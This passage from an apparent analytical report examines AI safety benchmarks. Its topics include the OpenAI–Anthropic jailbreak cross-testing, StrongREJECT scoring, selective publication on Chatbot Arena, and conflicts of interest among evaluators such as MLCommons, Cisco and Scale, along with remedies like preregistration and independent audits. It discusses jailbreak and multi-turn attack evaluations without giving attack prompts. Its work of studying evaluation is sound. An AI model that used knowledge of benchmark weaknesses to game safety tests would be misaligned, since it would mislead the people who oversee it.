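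OpenAI's staff read a large selection of the jailbreak failures and concluded that most of the apparent difference between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models came from errors by the automatic judge. The judge often marked a polite redirection as a failure, and it made this mistake more often with Claude. A reader who saw only the scores would have concluded that Claude was less safe.

Bowman and colleagues expected exchanges like this to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing, because they take a lot of organising and each company has to learn to use unfamiliar models. They thought publishing test materials would let more people take part. The two companies don't appear to have published a second exchange.

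### What readers can compare in system cards

A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, risks and test results. The 2025 exchange included several tests that OpenAI or Anthropic had already used in system cards or other public safety reports:

| Test | Who made it | What a reader could compare in 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| StrongREJECT v2 | University researchers made the original, and OpenAI adapted it | Different OpenAI models |
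| Password and phrase protection | OpenAI, building on earlier research | Different OpenAI models |
| Conflicts between system and user instructions | OpenAI | Different OpenAI models, with the bias towards the models it had probed |
| Automated behavioural audit | Anthropic | Different Claude models, if the scenarios and judge stayed the same |

Even StrongREJECT, which began as an academic benchmark, didn't give readers a common measure. The original has 313 requests, but OpenAI used 60 that it selected to fit its own policies, with about 20 variations of each. OpenAI's main score covers only the most harmful tenth of a model's responses. If a model completely resists 18 variations of a request and completely gives in to two, its average score is 0.9, but its score for the worst tenth is 0. Another company could report the average under the same benchmark name, and its model would look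 much safer even if the two models behaved identically.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that developers usually compare a new model with their own previous one. This can show whether the company is improving, but it doesn't help a buyer choose between companies. The 2025 exchange provided some of the missing comparisons because OpenAI also ran its three tests on Claude. To make system cards comparable, developers would need to use the same requests, attacks, judge and scoring rule, and to publish the settings they chose for each model.

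### What practitioners and benchmark makers report

Academic tests can also rest on unrealistic assumptions about attackers. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse et al., 2023) surveyed 271 people who worked with AI. Many said access to their training data and models was more restricted than researchers assumed. The assumptions behind attacks that steal models or private information matched practice especially poorly.

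In their survey, Grosse and colleagues found that all six of the settings they examined occurred in practice, though some were less common than the research literature might suggest. These findings are now partly out of date, because a company that keeps its model private may still connect it to an inbox, and anyone who can send an email there can then try to attack the model.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who had developed safety benchmarks. Four were working in industry at the time, and some of them also had academic experience. The industry participants said they didn't use published benchmarks to evaluate deployed systems. They relied on red teaming, logs of real conversations and user feedback, which let them change their tests as problems appeared.

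Only one of the five regularly updated his benchmark. He assumed that developers would soon train models on any prompt he published, so he estimated an expiry date for each dataset. Another had planned to maintain his benchmark but lost the incentive because he didn't know whether anyone was using it. A third said it was hard to get new data for an update.

Five interviews can reveal reasons that a larger survey might miss, but they can't show how common those reasons are. Li, Tang and colleagues found the participants through social media and their own professional contacts, so the five weren't a random sample. Even if they had been, the finding that four didn't update their benchmarks would be compatible with a true share of about 38 to 96 per cent. The participants had worked on subjects such as mental health, bias and toxicity, not attacks.

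Many of the code repositories in Solanke's catalogue are stale, which supports the claim that benchmarks are often poorly maintained. But OpenAI has tested its models with a version of StrongREJECT, so industry does make some use of academic benchmarks. Companies may use them to report on a model and then rely on private tests to decide what to fix.

### Openness and realism

The best argument for academic benchmarks is that outsiders can correct them, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute did with AgentDojo. Nobody outside Cisco can correct its verdicts unless Cisco shares the responses. Open tests are also cheaper for small companies and universities to use, and a researcher can change one part, such as the judge, to see how much it affects the results.

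Developers can train on published test cases, and researchers stop updating many academic benchmarks when they move to another project. A good result against HarmBench's original attacks is weak evidence that a model can resist newer ones.

Some academic attacks require access that most outsiders don't have, such as access to a model's parameters. But attackers can sometimes do without it by working on an open model first, and outsiders do have this access when a company publishes its model's parameters.

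Companies can test their AI systems using information that academics can't see, such as which filters are running, what users ask and which attacks have worked. A developer can add an attack to its tests the day after it appears, while a university group might not hear about it for months. This makes private testing better suited to finding and fixing faults quickly.

Companies' published tests don't always closely match real use. Cisco tested models without the filters and instructions that a finished product might have, and OpenAI and Anthropic relaxed some of their safeguards for each other's tests. These choices make sense for studying a model, but a bank can't use the results to judge how safe its own chatbot is.

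A bank would do better to first compare suppliers under the same rules on a public test, and then test its finished chatbot with attacks it keeps private. An outside evaluator could catch a faulty judge by inspecting the prompts and a sample of the verdicts, without the bank publishing them.

Better communication between users and makers would also help academic benchmarks last longer. Li, Tang and colleagues suggest that standards bodies such as NIST collect information about who uses each benchmark and pass it to the benchmark's makers. The makers would then know whether anyone still needs new test cases, though this wouldn't pay for them.

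## What commercial interests do to taxonomies and benchmarks

Someone making a judgement has a conflict of interest if they stand to gain from a particular result. Bias is a systematic error in the judgement itself. A company that sells filters for chatbots has a conflict of interest when it reports how many attacks chatbots fail to stop, but its figures may still be right. To show that the figures are biased, a critic needs something to compare them with, such as another judge's verdicts on the same responses or results the company left out.

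AI developers gain from good benchmark scores. Security vendors gain when threats look numerous and customers describe them in the vendors' terms. Consortia depend on members whose products they grade, and commercial evaluators rely on the companies they evaluate to give them access and pay their fees.

### Choosing which results to publish

A developer can improve its published score without falsifying anything. Suppose it has ten versions of a chatbot, and each one gives unsafe answers to 6 per cent of requests. If it tests each version on 200 requests and publishes only the lowest result, that result will average about 3.6 per cent, because chance makes some versions look safer than they are. This happens even if the judge is perfect and the test cases are secret.

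The best-documented case of this kind is Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It ranks models by voters' preferences, not safety, but developers who run private safety tests can also choose which results to publish. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some developers tested several unreleased models at once under anonymous labels, and that the Arena published a score only for the version the developer released. Meta tested 27 such models before it released Llama 4.

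To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model from Cohere, where most of them work. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. On the Arena's scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of votes that aren't ties, and a 17-point lead means about 52 per cent.

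LMArena, which runs the Arena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference is only noise. That is true, but a developer who can choose among scores benefits from noise. Each copy's score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way, so the best of 27 identical models would on average score about 22 points too high.

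The two sides also disagree about several other figures:

| Question | Singh and colleagues | LMArena | What the figures support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How much can private testing raise a score? | In simulations, about 100 points with 10 versions in one passage and 50 points with 20 in another | About 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero with new votes | The gain depends on how much the versions differ and how many votes they get |
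| How much of the data involves open models? | 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for models with public parameters | 40.9% for open models | Little real disagreement, since the first two figures add up to 38.6% |
| Does training on Arena data help? | It raised a model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a related test | ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and a model as judge, with no human votes | A large gain on a similar test, but not a measured gain on the Arena |
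| Who can test privately? | Meta, Google and Amazon did so most, and no academic laboratory did | Any provider, if there is capacity | Unequal use, but not a rule that excluded anyone |

New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, provided the final score excludes the old votes, but not the part that comes from a real difference between versions. LMArena sees that remaining gain as a benefit, because private testing helps developers find their best model. This is reasonable if other users want the same things as the Arena's voters. But in April 2025, Meta's high-ranking Llama 4 entry turned out to be an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that differed from the one people could download.

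The software developer Simon Willison objected that LMArena's response skipped the main point, which was that companies could test many models and leave the lower scores unpublished. LMArena has only partly dealt with this, since developers can still test several versions and receive the results privately. Under its September 2025 policy, it marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after release. It also keeps a public list of retired models.

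*The Leaderboard Illusion* is good evidence that selective publication can bias a ranking, though the size of the effect on the Arena is uncertain. The critics have a conflict of interest too. Eight of the 13 authors work for Cohere or its research laboratory, and Cohere competes with the companies that did most of the private testing. They disclose this and explain that Cohere's private tests in early 2025 were part of the experiment.

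Model developers can also choose which safety benchmark to report. They might pick one whose scores rise with general capability, or keep a familiar name for a modified test, as OpenAI did with StrongREJECT. These choices don't prove an intention to mislead, but readers can't tell how a model did on the tests its developer left out.

### When developers pay the evaluator

The Arena now earns money from companies whose models it ranks. It began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and became a company in April 2025. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that the Arena began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses in September 2025. By June 2026 these sales were running at $100 million a year, though customers pay for what they use and may not come back.

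*The Leaderboard Illusion* can't show whether these payments affect the ranking, because its data end before the paid service began. No published evidence shows that the Arena gives paying customers better scores. But the service gives them detailed analysis of what the Arena's users like, which customers could use to improve their public ranking without any favouritism. A list of customers would let outsiders check whether a model's rank tends to rise after its developer starts paying.

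Scale AI, which publishes safety leaderboards, has a similar conflict of interest. The Next Web lists it among the companies that help developers refine their models. In June 2025 Meta agreed to buy 49 per cent of Scale, so Scale ranks the models of a part-owner and of that owner's competitors. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) classes Scale and the Arena as private evaluators, organisations that hide some or all of how they evaluate models. This secrecy helps prevent developers from training on the test, but it also makes favouritism harder to detect.

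Ownership can also affect a taxonomy through the data its makers use. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it was buying Promptfoo, the testing company whose database supplied the papers for Iyer and colleagues' taxonomy. The purchase was subject to closing conditions, and OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for business agents. OpenAI said more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies used Promptfoo's tools.

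This gives OpenAI conflicting interests, because attacks on its models could embarrass it, but a long list of attacks could help sell its testing tools. There is no evidence that OpenAI has influenced the database. Iyer and colleagues published a list of the papers they used, so an outsider could check whether later versions leave out papers about OpenAI's models. But without published inclusion criteria, it would be hard to tell whether an omission was improper.

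### A consortium that grades its members' products

MLCommons has the US tax status of a business association and more than 125 members. Its board includes people from universities and from small and large companies. Its safety working group includes academics, civil society representatives and technical staff from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). One of the three chairs of the AILuminate project works for Google, whose chatbots were among the first that MLCommons graded.

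For those first results, MLCommons chose Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI because of public interest in them. Ghosh and colleagues write that the project's sponsors could also choose to be included. Giving sponsors this choice is a mild form of selective publication, because a sponsor that expects a bad grade can stay out. Nothing published shows that a sponsor did this.

In *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, MLCommons responds to the question of conflicts of interest. It says that its directors have a legal duty to the organisation, that it defines its tests through an open process, and that several outside suppliers write the prompts. It also sees little long-term incentive to cheat. These are good safeguards against favouring one member over another, but weaker ones against the interest all members share in good grades being easy to get.

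The evidence on whether AILuminate v1.0 grades leniently is mixed. No system received the top grade, Excellent, so MLCommons didn't set the scale to give its members full marks. But MLCommons describes "Good" as a "competitive" level of safety in one answer and as the "minimum acceptable" level in the next. A buyer who reads only the first description might think a chatbot did well when it only met the minimum.

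The publication rules protect the benchmark from misuse, but they also limit criticism. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* forbid anyone to publish results from the practice or demonstration tests. This stops a company from advertising the best of twenty practice runs. As written, it also stops a university from publishing a chatbot's poor results on the demonstration prompts, even though MLCommons released those prompts under a licence that lets people reuse them with credit. The guidelines also forbid comparing AILuminate results with those of other benchmarks, which is a basic way to check validity.

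Private practice tests can produce the same selection problem as on the Arena. The online practice test uses the same judge as the official test and, according to MLCommons, closely approximates the official results. A developer can therefore learn its likely grade before asking for an official one. MLCommons says developers "can" publish official results but doesn't say they must. If developers with poor practice results don't take the official test, the published grades will make the industry look safer than it is.

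### The 39 unnamed systems

MLCommons withheld the names of all 39 text models in version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark. Goel and colleagues say this was because they were testing the method, not ranking the models. Following MLCommons' policy for unfinished benchmarks, they tested only models with public parameters and reported the results anonymously. Without that explanation, the anonymity could look like a way to protect MLCommons' members, since almost all the models received lower grades under attack.

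The explanation is plausible because the judge's many false alarms could have made a named ranking unfair to some developers. The policy applied to every model, whether or not a member had made it. This is therefore evidence of a conflict of interest, but not of bias.

The decision still kept buyers from using the results to choose a model. MLCommons also didn't test closed models such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's flagships. MLCommons said it would name the systems in version 1.0, which was overdue by mid-2026. A better test of its independence will be whether it publishes bad jailbreak grades for its members' products once it has a reliable judge.

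### Security vendors and their categories

Cisco sells AI security products, tests other companies' models, and employs two of the six people who wrote NIST's attack taxonomy. Both joined through Cisco's 2024 purchase of the start-up Robust Intelligence. NIST corrected the author affiliations a few days after publishing the 2025 edition, citing "recent corporate acquisitions" on its publication page.

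A vendor could influence a taxonomy by arguing that the attacks its product detects should have their own categories. No published evidence shows that this happened at NIST. The other authors came from NIST, a university, and the US and UK government AI institutes, and NIST took public comments on a draft. People who defend real systems also know things about attacks that academics may not. The OWASP lists raise the same issue. Steve Wilson, who led the first list for language-model applications, was then chief product officer at Contrast Security, which sells software for securing applications. The many other volunteers and the rounds of voting limited his influence, although voting wouldn't correct a bias that most of the volunteers shared.

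Vendors' reports show their interests more directly. Conley and Chang write that existing benchmarks understate the risk from attackers who keep trying, and refer readers to Cisco's own leaderboard. Their criticism is fair, because most safety benchmarks test one message at a time. But they also recommend a manual review for any model whose attack success rate differs by more than 15 percentage points between single messages and conversations. Six of the seven models from Cisco's study in the earlier table would need a review, including two from Amazon that did better in conversations. A rule that flags so many models would create work for companies like Cisco, whether or not Conley and Chang intended this.

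Palo Alto Networks, which employs Iyer and colleagues, also gains when attacks look numerous and existing tests look inadequate. Some of the researchers' choices went against that interest. They merged different names for the same attack, which made the total smaller, and they corrected 33 false claims that an attack was new. Their headline figure of 25 per cent coverage suits a security vendor, but they published their data and code under open licences, so critics can recalculate the figure with other weights.

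### What companies contribute

Companies have money, data and staff that university groups usually lack. Ghosh and colleagues argue that a consortium can keep improving a benchmark for longer than academia alone could. Many academic benchmarks have abandoned code repositories, which supports their argument. The Arena has collected more than 10 million votes and raised $250 million from investors, far more than a university could normally spend on a leaderboard.

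Buyers can also reward honest measurement. A bank that loses money because of a misleading safety score has a reason to switch evaluators, which gives evaluators a reason to protect their reputations.

This works only if buyers can tell that a score was wrong. A bank may never learn that its chatbot helped a fraudster, and it can't easily find out how a rival product would have behaved. A developer that buys a private evaluation wants accurate results because it needs to find faults, but it may prefer a flattering public ranking. The Arena's revenue shows strong demand for evaluation, but some of that revenue comes from developers, so it isn't good evidence that the market rewards accurate public scores.

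### What each remedy would fix

Benchmark makers can easily disclose who paid for a benchmark, who wrote it, and which tested companies are customers or members. Readers can use these disclosures to decide where to look for bias, but disclosure doesn't remove any. Disclosures also go out of date when companies buy each other, as NIST's correction shows, so benchmark makers need to update them.

Hidden test sets stop developers from training on the cases, but a developer can still test ten versions and publish only the best score. Selective publication was possible even on the Arena, where prompts are hard to memorise because users write new ones all the time.

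Preregistration addresses selective publication by having the developer state, before testing, which versions it will test, on which benchmark and how many times, and then publish every result. Medicine offers some evidence that this works. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. Registration of the main outcome became a requirement in 2000. Before then, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Other things also changed over that time, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

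Singh and colleagues similarly propose that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit each provider to, for example, three private versions at a time. Developers may object that this would reveal unreleased products. A compromise would be to publish the number of versions and the range of their scores without describing the versions. Readers could then see that a score was the best of 27 versions.

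An outside evaluator can help when a company might judge its own product leniently, but an evaluator that depends on the company for its next contract isn't fully independent. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, reports an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. The experiment randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid those auditors from a central fund, and randomly checked their work. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show how much the source of the money mattered, but it suggests that a shared fund and random assignment would be worth trying for AI evaluations.

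An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. The evaluator could find selective reporting that outsiders can't see, such as a failed test that the company left out of a system card, and could check whether the tested model is the one customers receive. However, the company controls the building, the computers and often the confidentiality agreement. The evaluator therefore needs the right to publish unfavourable findings, and a contract that the company can't end because of them.

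Companies with bad results have the least reason to accept any of these remedies voluntarily, which is the main argument for legal requirements. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing their most advanced models for catastrophic risks. A developer that used no outside evaluator must therefore disclose that, but the law doesn't require it to hire one.

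The EU's AI Act goes further by allowing the European Commission to demand access to general-purpose models and evaluate them itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start enforcing its rules for these models in August 2026. These powers could overcome a developer's refusal to cooperate, but the Act doesn't require regular audits of every model. The Commission's evaluators would still have to choose test cases and a judge to score the model's responses, and a legal right of access doesn't ensure that either is valid.
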